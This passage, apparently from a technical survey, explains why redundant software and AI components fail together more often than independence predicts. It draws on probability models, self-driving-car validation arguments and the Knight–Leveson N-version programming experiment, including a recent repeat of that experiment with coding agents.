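Dividing the formula by $p$ gives the probability that B fails on an input where A has failed. This probability is $p+\phi(1-p)$, which is close to $\phi$ when $\phi$ is much larger than $p$. If $p$ is $10^{-4}$ and $\phi$ is 0.01, B fails on about one in a hundred of the inputs where A fails, compared with one in ten thousand if their failures were independent. Adding B therefore reduces the probability of system failure by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000.

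*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses German road deaths to estimate how many labelled camera images would directly show that a self-driving car's AI detects other road users safely enough. Even the most favourable scenario requires 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about 1.2 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's annual economic output. If two redundant subsystems failed independently, testing them separately would take 52 million images. With a failure correlation of 0.01, it would take 37 billion. Several inputs are admitted guesses, such as how much safer than a human the car should be, but the gap between 52 million and 37 billion comes mostly from the correlation.

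The correlation itself needs evidence as well. For the two-component saving to hold, phi must be about as small as the failure probability of one component, which is the square root of the system's target $p_{\text{tol}}$. Gottschalk and colleagues ask how many paired observations would show this in the best case, where the true correlation is exactly zero. A standard confidence interval for a correlation coefficient gives

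$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{\text{tol}}},$$

where $z$ depends on the confidence level and $z^2$ runs from about 3 to 14. A direct test of the whole system takes between 3 and 9 divided by $p_{\text{tol}}$. Proving that the correlation is low enough therefore costs about as much as the test it was meant to replace.

The $3/n$ bound gives the same result without any theory of correlation coefficients. To claim a joint failure probability of at most $q$, a tester needs about $3/q$ paired tests, even if no joint failures occur. This number is the same whether the tester reports the result as a bound on phi, on the interaction part or on the joint failure probability itself.

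### Testing one component on the other's failures

Only inputs on which A fails can produce a joint failure, so a tester might try to save work by running B on those inputs alone. Write the joint probability as

$$p_{AB}=p_A\times P(B \text{ fails}\mid A \text{ fails}).$$

Suppose A fails on one input in 10,000 and the target for joint failure is $10^{-8}$. Then B may fail on at most one in 10,000 of A's failures. Showing this with 95% confidence requires B to give the right answer on 30,000 inputs where A fails. B runs on only those 30,000 inputs, but finding them means running A on 300 million, as many as a direct test of the pair would need. In general, if A fails with probability $p_A$ and the target is $q$, the tester needs $3p_A/q$ failures of A. Each takes $1/p_A$ inputs to find on average, so the total is $3/q$ whatever the value of $p_A$.

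The tester runs B 30,000 times instead of 300 million, which helps if B is slow or expensive, as a human reviewer might be. The tester still has to run A on all 300 million inputs and recognise each of its failures.

The method saves more testing if failures of A are easy to obtain. They might be on record from years of wide use, or engineers might know of a fault in A and be able to generate inputs that trigger it. But the sample has to resemble the failures that A will have in real use. User reports contain mostly the failures that users noticed. Failures from a known fault represent only that fault, and developers will normally repair it, so A's remaining failures will be different. Most archives also hold too few failures for the flight-control target. If A fails at $10^{-4}$ per hour and the pair is allowed to fail at $10^{-9}$, the tester needs 300,000 representative failures of A.

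A test that compares two versions' outputs cannot put an upper limit on how often both give the same wrong answer, however long it runs. The tester runs both versions on millions of inputs and investigates only the disagreements, so nobody has to know the right answers in advance. This finds nearly all the cases where one version fails alone. But when both give the same wrong answer, the tester sees no disagreement, and these are the failures that get through a majority vote.

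### Approximate independence in self-driving cars

The best argument for testing components separately comes from work on self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out driving rules and proved that no collisions happen if every road user follows them. A car can follow the rules only if its sensing system describes the road correctly, so sensing errors can still cause accidents. They calculated that checking the sensing system without further assumptions would take more than a billion hours of driving data.

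Their further assumption is weaker than independence. They call two subsystems *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

$$P(A \wedge B \text{ fail}) \le c\,P(A \text{ fails})\,P(B \text{ fails}).$$

Exact independence satisfies this condition with $c=1$, and a larger $c$ allows the subsystems to fail together more often than independence predicts. The condition sets only an upper limit because less frequent joint failure is not a problem. If $c$ is known, a system target of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires each subsystem to fail at no more than $\sqrt{10^{-9}/c}$ per hour. When either of two subsystems alone can keep the car safe, the $3/n$ bound then gives the number of failure-free driving hours each one needs.

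| Assumed $c$ | Permitted failure rate of each subsystem, per hour | Clean hours for each at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 95,000 |
| 100 | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | 950,000 |
| 10,000 | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | 9.5 million |

A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would cover 95,000 hours in about three months. The argument is hard to dismiss because test time grows only with the square root of $c$, so a manufacturer who has underestimated $c$ by a factor of 100 can make up for it with ten times as much driving. Even the test in the table's bottom row is about 300 times shorter than a direct test. The manufacturer only needs an upper limit on $c$ that is generous enough, and may hope to get one from physics. A camera and a radar detect a pedestrian in different ways, and low sun that blinds the camera doesn't affect the radar.

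A shorter test also makes it possible to keep improving the software. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that any update restarts the validation. The paper sets a goal of one dangerous sensing failure in $10^7$ hours, which would take thousands of years of ordinary driving to check. It proposes testing two sensing systems to $10^4$ hours each and multiplying the two figures, for a combined $10^8$ hours.

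This calculation assumes full independence, and the correct answer also depends on how long a sensing failure lasts, which neither component's failure rate includes. Multiplying two hourly failure probabilities gives the probability that both systems fail within the same hour. If they have to fail within the same second to cause an accident, the same rule gives 360 billion hours instead of 100 million.

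The more careful version of the argument depends on the value of $c$, which the component tests don't provide. Suppose both subsystems run for 95,000 hours without a failure, as in the first row of the table. There is then no overlap to measure, and the joint failure rate could still be as high as $3.2\times10^{-5}$ per hour. That corresponds to a $c$ of about 31,600, the value for two subsystems that always fail together. To confirm $c$ at the required level, a test has to bound the joint failure rate at $10^{-9}$ per hour, which takes three billion hours in every row of the table.

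A manufacturer could instead estimate $c$ from minor sensing errors, which happen often enough to count, and assume the same value applies to dangerous ones. But $c$ is the share of A's failures that B also has, divided by B's own failure rate, so it is unlikely to stay the same when the failure rate changes. Suppose B shares one in ten of A's failures. If each subsystem makes a minor error once in a hundred hours, $c$ is 10. If each makes dangerous errors at a rate of $3.2\times10^{-5}$ per hour, with the same one-in-ten overlap, $c$ is more than 3,000. It stays at 10 only if the overlap shrinks in proportion to the failure rate, and checking that would require observing dangerous errors that coincide.

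Driving tests of feasible length can't settle the value of $c$, so choosing it takes an engineering judgement about shared causes of failure, like the one safety engineers make when they choose common-cause factors for hardware. The physical differences between sensors are reasonable grounds for believing that $c$ is moderate, but weaker grounds where the subsystems share training data or an object is strange enough to confuse both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have replaced an assumption that is almost certainly false with one that may well be true, and a reviewer can ask for the reasons behind a particular value of $c$.

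### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Some statements about joint failure hold whatever the dependence. If A and B fail with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then

$$\max(0,\;p_A+p_B-1)\;\le\;p_{AB}\;\le\;\min(p_A,\,p_B).$$

If two components each fail on one input in 10,000, the probability that both fail together lies between zero and one in 10,000. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Both limits are possible, so the individual failure rates guarantee only that the pair is at least as reliable as its better member. Any further credit for redundancy requires evidence about how often both components fail on the same input.

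In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an August 2026 preprint, the independent researchers Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj look for a middle way between assuming independence and assuming nothing. They mainly study chains, where every component has to succeed, though they also report an experiment on pairs of AI agents. If components tend to fail on the same inputs, a chain succeeds more often than the product rule predicts, while a redundant system fails more often. The bound that assumes nothing can be useless for a chain. Four components that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed on the same input, so the guaranteed success rate is zero, compared with 32% under the product rule.

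The certificate uses measurements of how often components succeed together to give a lower bound above zero on the chance that all of them succeed. The tester counts how often each component, each pair and, if possible, each group of three succeeds. The tester then computes an exact confidence interval for each of these success rates, widening the intervals so that they are all correct at once with the stated confidence. With $m$ components there are $2^m$ possible patterns of success and failure, and many ways of assigning probabilities to them that agree with the intervals. The certified figure is the lowest chance that all components succeed under any such assignment. The tester finds it with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints.

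The true probabilities are among the candidates whenever all the intervals are correct, so the certificate needs no assumption about dependence between components. It does require independent runs from the same distribution, and it covers only the components and the mix of tasks in the test. In 717 runs of a system with four AI agents, counts for single agents and pairs gave a guaranteed success rate of 25%. Adding the counts for groups of three raised it to 41%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that when the same probabilities are known exactly, no method can guarantee a higher success rate than the certificate does, because some pattern of dependence that fits them has exactly that rate.

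The certificate is much less useful for a redundant pair with an ultra-high reliability target. One could reverse the linear program to find the largest joint failure probability that fits the data, but with only two components the tester has already counted joint failures directly, so the best available limit is the confidence interval from that count. If the tester has seen no joint failures in $n$ runs, that limit is about $3/n$ again. For three versions under a vote, the tester has to measure each pair's joint failure probability just as precisely, because the system fails whenever two versions fail together.

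A fitted model of the dependence can produce estimates far below $3/n$, but its confidence limits can be wrong if the model is wrong. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, gives each component a hidden score that partly depends on a factor common to all components. A component fails when its score falls below a threshold. The analyst estimates the strength of the common factor and reports a lower confidence limit on the system's success rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the fitted model overstates the true success rate, the chance that this limit is correct falls to zero as the data grow. The limit's safety margin allows for sampling error and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the model's own error stays the same. Eventually the margin is smaller than the error, and the limit lies above the true success rate.

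In one example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The Gaussian model gives a 39.2% chance that all three succeed. A different pattern of dependence gives 33.0%, but its figures for single components and pairs are the same, so no amount of data on singles and pairs can distinguish the two.

In the same example, all three components fail together on 20.4% of inputs under the Gaussian model and on 26.5% under the other pattern. If the other pattern is the true one, an engineer who relied on the Gaussian model for a system that needs only one working component would underestimate its failure probability by almost a quarter. Running all three components together a few hundred times would expose the mistake at these failure rates, but the same check would take billions of hours at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

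## Probability models of why separate versions fail on the same inputs

Feasible testing can't show how often two highly reliable versions fail together, but probability theory gives a reason to expect more joint failures than the product rule predicts. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) assumed that programming teams never influence each other, which is the best case for N-version programming. They proved that the teams' programs still fail dependently, on average, unless every input is equally hard.

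### Drawing programs at random

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both the input and the program are random. The input comes from the operational profile, as before. The model treats a team's work as picking one program from all those that could be written to a given specification, with some more likely to be picked than others. A finished program always handles a given input the same way, so the uncertainty about how a single input will be handled comes entirely from not knowing which program the team will write.

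The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a program picked in this way fails on input $x$. Two isolated teams make two separate picks. On a fixed input $x$, each program fails with probability $\theta(x)$ whatever the other one does, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. In use, however, the input $X$ is itself random. Averaging over the operational profile gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big).$$

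The second equality follows from the definition of variance. $E[\theta(X)]$ is the mean failure probability of one version, so its square is the probability that the product rule gives for two versions failing together. The variance is the average interaction term for a pair of versions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in practice have the same difficulty.

Suppose that 1% of inputs have difficulty 0.1 and the rest have difficulty 0. A version then fails with probability $0.01\times0.1=10^{-3}$, and two versions fail together with probability $0.01\times0.1^2=10^{-4}$. The product rule gives $10^{-6}$, which is a hundred times too low. If version A fails, the input must belong to the hard 1%, where version B fails one time in ten. In general,

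$$P(B \text{ fails}\mid A \text{ fails}) = E[\theta(X)]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))}{E[\theta(X)]}.$$

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an aircraft landing in severe wind shear. The right response is harder to program than level flight in good weather, so one version's failure suggests that the conditions are the kind other programmers also got wrong.

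The mean failure probability doesn't determine how much the versions' failures overlap. It is $10^{-3}$ throughout the table, and only the concentration of difficulty across inputs changes.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Difficulty of those inputs | Mean probability of joint failure | Multiple of the product-rule figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | $10^{-5}$ | 10 |
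| 1% | 0.1 | $10^{-4}$ | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 |

In the last row, every version fails on the same inputs, so a second version adds nothing. Eckhardt and Lee warn against equating low difficulty with independence. If every input had a difficulty of 0.3, failures would be independent, but the programs would be very unreliable.

Better programming can also make the product rule less accurate. Suppose improved methods shrink the hard group from 1% of inputs to 0.01% but leave its difficulty at 0.1. A version now fails with probability $10^{-5}$ and a pair with probability $10^{-6}$, which is 10,000 times the product. If the improvement instead lowers the difficulty of the original 1% to 0.001, a version again fails with probability $10^{-5}$, but a pair fails with probability $10^{-8}$, which is still 100 times the product. Measuring each version's failure rate separately can't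 distinguish these cases.

### Independent development and independent failure

Littlewood complains that builders of fault-tolerant systems used to speak of developing versions "independently" to get "independent" versions that would fail "independently", as if the word meant the same thing each time. Two teams develop versions independently if neither team's choice of program influences the other's. This guarantees only that the versions fail independently on each *fixed* input. To find the probability that both fail by multiplying their individual failure probabilities, they must fail independently on a randomly chosen input.

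Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the difference with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the tosses don't affect each other. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability $0.5\times0.4^2+0.5\times0.6^2=0.26$ rather than 0.25, because both are tossed under the same condition.

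So keeping the teams apart is not enough to make the product rule valid. The rule also requires programmers to be as likely to get level flight wrong as wind shear. Eckhardt and Lee point out that anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities implicitly assumes this.

An input can be "difficult" in this sense without puzzling anybody. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, traced some joint failures in programs for reactor protection to the logic of the task. Suppose a program has to raise an alarm if any of several conditions holds, and two versions miscalculate the same condition at random and for unrelated reasons. If another condition holds anyway, the alarm sounds and the mistake has no effect. The mistakes matter only on the fraction $s$ of inputs where all the other conditions are false. If the versions miscalculate with probabilities $a$ and $b$, they fail with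 probabilities $as$ and $bs$ and fail together with probability $abs$. Dividing by the product of the two failure probabilities gives

$$\frac{abs}{(as)(bs)}=\frac{1}{s}.$$

If the other conditions are all false on 1% of inputs, the versions fail together a hundred times as often as the product rule predicts, even though their internal mistakes are independent.

### Adding more versions to a vote

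If two versions fail together too often, a designer might add more versions. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for an invented population of programs. About 99% of inputs have difficulty 0, and the rest have difficulties between 0.01 and 0.10, with higher values rarer. The mean probability that a version fails is about $2\times10^{-4}$. If versions failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail with a probability below $10^{-9}$, but with these varying difficulties it takes seventeen versions to get below that level.

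Most programmers get inputs with a difficulty above 0.5 wrong, so each added version makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability is lowest with seven versions and rises if the designer adds more. They also proved that if no input has a difficulty above 0.5, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version. A mean failure probability below 0.5 would be enough to guarantee this if versions failed independently, but it is not enough in their model.

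### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all draw from the same population of programs, so what is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. A project manager can require the teams to use different programming languages or testing methods, for example. Method A then has its own difficulty function $\theta_A$ and method B has $\theta_B$. The two programs still fail independently on each fixed input, so averaging over inputs gives

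$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big).$$

A covariance replaces the variance, and unlike a variance, it can be negative. If inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the two versions may fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

This example has two groups of hard inputs, each making up 1% of the operational profile, and every other input has difficulty 0. Method B's strengths and weaknesses are the reverse of method A's. In every row of the table, a single version fails with probability $10^{-3}$, so the product rule gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ that both versions in a pair fail.

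| Difficulty under A in the two groups | Difficulty under B in the two groups | Joint failure, two A versions | Joint failure, one A and one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.05 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.09 | $8.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.0995 and 0.0005 | 0.0005 and 0.0995 | $9.9\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0.1 | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0 |

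In the second row, mixing the methods cuts joint failures by more than three quarters. But the mixed pair still fails together 18 times as often as the product rule predicts, even though the methods have opposite weaknesses, because the other 98% of inputs are easy under both. For the pair to fail together less often than the product rule predicts, each method has to fail on fewer than about one in 2,000 of the inputs where the other fails almost one time in ten.

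The advantage of mixing doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The average of $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$ can't be negative, so

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]\le\tfrac12\big(E[\theta_A^2]+E[\theta_B^2]\big).$$

On average, a mixed pair, with one A version and one B version, is at least as reliable as the midpoint between a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. A manager with no reason to prefer two A versions to two B versions, or the reverse, should build the mixed pair.

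*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) lists several exceptions to the general advice to build versions with different methods. If method B tends to produce much worse programs than method A, two versions built with A may be safer than one built with each. Two mediocre methods may also make a better pair than the two best methods if the mediocre ones differ more in their weaknesses. In a two-of-three voting system, mixing methods can reduce the system's reliability even when all the methods are equally reliable on average.

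Negative covariance has at least one plausible mechanism. Bishop describes two faulty yes/no functions that did the same job in different programs. One always gave 1 when it failed, and the other always gave 0, so one was right whenever the other was wrong. But nobody can count on getting such a pair. Littlewood and colleagues mention one set of experimental data with a negative covariance, from programs with deliberately planted errors, and they call the case rather contrived. Finding it took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, far more than a real project would have.

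### From the average pair to a particular pair

These results concern averages over all the programs that teams might have written, while an aircraft carries one particular set. A toy example from Littlewood and colleagues, with only five possible inputs and four possible programs, shows how much the two can differ. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, so the product rule puts the probability that both programs in a pair fail at about 0.000034. The true mean is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. The table, calculated from the same data, lists the pairs that two isolated teams could produce.

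| Inputs on which both programs fail | Chance of getting such a pair | Probability of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42% | 0 |
| input 5 | 9% | 0.0005 |
| input 4 | 12% | 0.0045 |
| inputs 2 and 4 | 1% | 0.0055 |
| inputs 3 and 4 | 36% | 0.0085 |

No pair of versions fails together exactly as often as the average. The most likely result is a pair that never fails together, and the next most likely is a pair that fails together more than twice as often as the average. Eckhardt and Lee note that a particular pair may fail together less often than independence predicts, and that this does not refute their theorem, just as two heads in a row do not prove a coin biased.

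Averages can also understate the value of a second version. In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version only halves the mean failure probability, from $10^{-3}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$, but the failure probability that 99% of systems stay within falls tenfold, from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$. This could happen if the good programs share a few faults while the bad ones have many further faults in different places. The second version does little for a typical system but protects the buyer against an unusually bad program.

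Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, therefore turned to predicting the reliability of a specific pair. The later survey by Littlewood and colleagues sets out a method that uses data a tester can collect. The tester divides the inputs into classes $S_i$, such as modes of operation, and measures how often each version fails in each class. If the versions fail independently or with positive correlation within every class, then

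$$p_{AB}\;\ge\;\sum_i P(S_i)\,P(A\text{ fails}\mid S_i)\,P(B\text{ fails}\mid S_i).$$

Suppose that 1% of a flight computer's inputs arrive in severe turbulence, and that each of two versions fails on 1% of those inputs and almost never on others. Each version's overall failure probability is $10^{-4}$, so the product rule gives $10^{-8}$ for the pair. Summing the probability that both fail over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs, gives $10^{-6}$.

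Littlewood and colleagues call the sum a claim limit, because a regulator can use it to reject any more optimistic figure. It is a useful check on a manufacturer who has multiplied two failure probabilities. But the true joint failure probability may be far above the limit, so the calculation can't show that a system is good enough.

### Measuring difficulty where failures are rare

Estimating the variance or covariance requires knowing how difficulty varies across inputs. To measure $\theta(x)$ for even one input, researchers would have to commission many programs for the same task and count how many fail on that input. A real project has two or three versions and a vast number of possible inputs. Littlewood contrasts this with hardware, for which Hughes derived much the same result in 1987 from the varying stress of operating environments. A plant may have records of many similar pumps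 working in relatively few kinds of environment, and engineers can use these to estimate how failure rates vary.

More versions wouldn't solve the problem at ultra-high reliability. An input that occurs once in a billion runs and makes every version fail adds $10^{-9}$ to the joint failure probability. Even with a thousand versions, researchers would need to test about three billion random inputs to rule out such an input with 95% confidence.

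Butler and Finelli divide models of joint failure into those that contain only measurable quantities and those that contain quantities nobody can feasibly measure. They call the second kind useless for quantifying ultra-high reliability. The difficulty function is one of these unmeasurable quantities. An analyst could assume a standard shape for the distribution of difficulty and fit it to the failures seen in tests, but nobody can check that shape in the ultra-high reliability range, which is also Butler and Finelli's objection to formulas for dependence.

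Suppose that test results fit a constant difficulty of $10^{-5}$, which implies a probability of $10^{-10}$ that two versions fail together. If every version also fails on one input in a hundred million, each version's own failure probability rises by 0.1%, too little to notice, but the joint failure probability rises to about $10^{-8}$, a hundred times the fitted value. A test on ten million inputs has a 90% chance of missing this shared failure, however many versions are tested.

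Littlewood and colleagues don't claim to have overcome this objection. They conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between versions rather than assume it, and that diversity does little to make a finished system easier to assess. They see the models as a guide to design decisions and a possible source of prior beliefs that an assessor would update with test results. For continuously running control systems, they also consider models in which the system moves between operating conditions, each with its own rates of single and joint failure. Such a model can predict the reliability of a specific system once testers have estimated all the rates, but Littlewood and colleagues find that estimating them usually costs at least as much as testing the whole system directly.

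## Experiments with separately written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why separately written programs should fail together more often than the product rule predicts, but not how much more often for a real task. To measure that, researchers have to collect many programs for the same task, run them on the same inputs and count the joint failures. The best-known experiment of this kind took place in 1984, before Eckhardt and Lee published their model.

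### Twenty-seven versions of a launch decision

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes/no results, the last of which is the launch decision.

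Knight and Leveson tried to remove the obvious causes of joint failure. An earlier experiment with the same task had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so they rewrote it. They had the students work alone and told them not to discuss the project. Students asked questions by email, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. All the programs used the same routine to compare real numbers, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't count as failures.

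Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. This produced 27 versions, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of operation.

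Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. The average was 702 failures per million inputs. Most programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the probabilities of no failure, exactly one failure and more than one are

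$$P_0=\prod_i(1-p_i),\qquad P_1=P_0\sum_i\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1.$$

With $n$ inputs, of which $K$ make at least two versions fail, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}.$$

If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would give between 126 and 127 inputs in a million on which at least two versions failed. The actual number was 1,255, which gives $z=100.51$. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

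The overlap varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Only 0.3 joint failures would be expected if they failed independently, and the correlation between their failures (phi) is about 0.59. Version 22, the least reliable, failed 9,656 times but shared only 15 failures with version 6, close to the 11 expected under independence. A project that happened to pick versions 6 and 22 would have had little reason to doubt the product rule.

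Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application in their experiment. They said that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence suggests, but did not claim that it doesn't work. They advised against relying on it in crucial systems until more evidence was available.

### Shared mistakes and shared failures

The failures came from 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. But programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This would be correct in exact arithmetic, but limited precision made it wrong in borderline cases. The fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, yet it caused only eight joint failures.

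Another mistake produced much more overlap. The program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

Knight and Leveson did not attribute any of the common faults to the specification. They suggested that some parts of the task may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that compilers and testing may catch slips that only one programmer makes more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, the faults left after testing would overlap more than the faults programmers originally made.

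### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Nearly five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that Knight and Leveson had measured only a casual programming process. He said N-version programming is a rigorous development method that, properly applied, would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his own published definition, and that their programs were better than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of the inputs, compared with 0.07% in theirs. They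 admitted that the comparison might be unfair, since the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 cases completely unacceptable for critical software. According to Knight and Leveson, the students had already tested their programs, and the acceptance test only made sure that each was fit for the experiment. They also cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

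Avizienis and Lyu also considered the task too small to leave much room for diversity. Their own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, had a 64-page specification, compared with six pages for Knight and Leveson's. Knight and Leveson answered that both tasks were small by industrial standards, and that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, leaving programmers fewer choices.

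The six-language experiment was also the critics' main evidence that careful development gives a different result. They had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But nobody had published a test of whether the six versions failed independently, and a count of identical faults cannot replace one, because different faults can also make versions fail together. In the Knight–Leveson programs, many faults that did so looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code.

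Joseph made a better point about voting. When two versions are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and passes on neither answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without an answer has still failed, and that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same figures. Their reply is right for a system that has to keep working, but weaker for one that can stop safely, such as the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which disconnects itself when its two programs disagree.

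Some evidence supports the critics' view of development methods. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk as showing that better training, stable specifications and cleaner development can drastically reduce joint failures. This supports careful N-version programming, but it doesn't establish the independence that the product rule requires, because better programs can still fail on the same inputs.

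### The NASA experiment

A larger experiment sponsored by NASA answered part of the criticism by using a development method close to UCLA's. The research team included both Knight and Kelly. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. They estimated the reliability of multi-version systems under a model of dependent failures and compared this estimate with one that assumed independence.

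Knight and Leveson give some of the results from a manuscript of the paper. In 921,000 simulated uses, the average version failed with probability 0.006 and the average three-version system with probability 0.0002, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 30. Eckhardt's team also rejected independence. If every version failed independently with probability 0.006, a two-of-three vote would fail with probability of about 0.0001, roughly half the actual figure. This ratio is crude because the published figures have only one significant digit, but the gap is much smaller than in the Knight–Leveson experiment.

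### Three versions or one good one

A second or third version may still be worth paying for even if versions don't fail independently. While the NASA experiment was in progress, Campbell, Deimel and colleagues proposed using its data to design a companion experiment on cost-effectiveness. Hatton reanalysed the Knight–Leveson data in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) and concluded that diverse programs running in parallel are significantly better than the best single version developers could then produce, especially where failure is expensive.

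Knight and Leveson counted how many versions failed on each input, and the gain from voting can be calculated from these counts. Averaged over all 2,925 ways of choosing three of the 27 versions, a two-of-three vote fails on about 37 inputs in a million. A single version fails on 702, so voting removes about 95% of the failures. Under the product rule, the average voted system would fail on only 1.1 inputs in a million, so dependence makes its failure rate more than thirty times higher.

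Hatton's opponents question whether writing several versions is the best use of the money. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a researcher's blog post, Lui Sha argued in 2001 that developers with a finite budget should almost always spend it on one reliable program rather than three that vote. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini accept that the known experiments favour diversity, but only "on average".

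The Knight–Leveson data give some support both to voting among diverse programs and to testing a single program more. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and a buyer who could identify one of them would not have needed a vote. The acceptance test couldn't identify them, because all 27 versions had passed it. But a few thousand more tests would usually catch a version that fails 700 times in a million, and would cost much less than two more programs. At these failure rates, extra testing is a serious alternative to diversity. It becomes a weaker alternative as the target gets stricter and more tests are needed.

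### The same specification, forty years later

AI models have made extra versions very cheap to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. They used five agent systems with 23 underlying models and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, which made 69 combinations. The agents received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and the comparison routine. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case acceptance test.

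In tests on a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of such inputs would have been 115.36. The test statistic was 29.20, so Ron and colleagues rejected independence as firmly as Knight and Leveson had.

Joint failures are 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times in 1986, largely because the worst program raises the prediction. That program fails so often that its failures should coincide with others' by chance alone, and it accounts for about three quarters of the 115 predicted joint failures. Without it, the prediction drops to about 30, while at least 419 joint failures remain. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures range from 17 times the prediction for Python to 155 times for Pascal.

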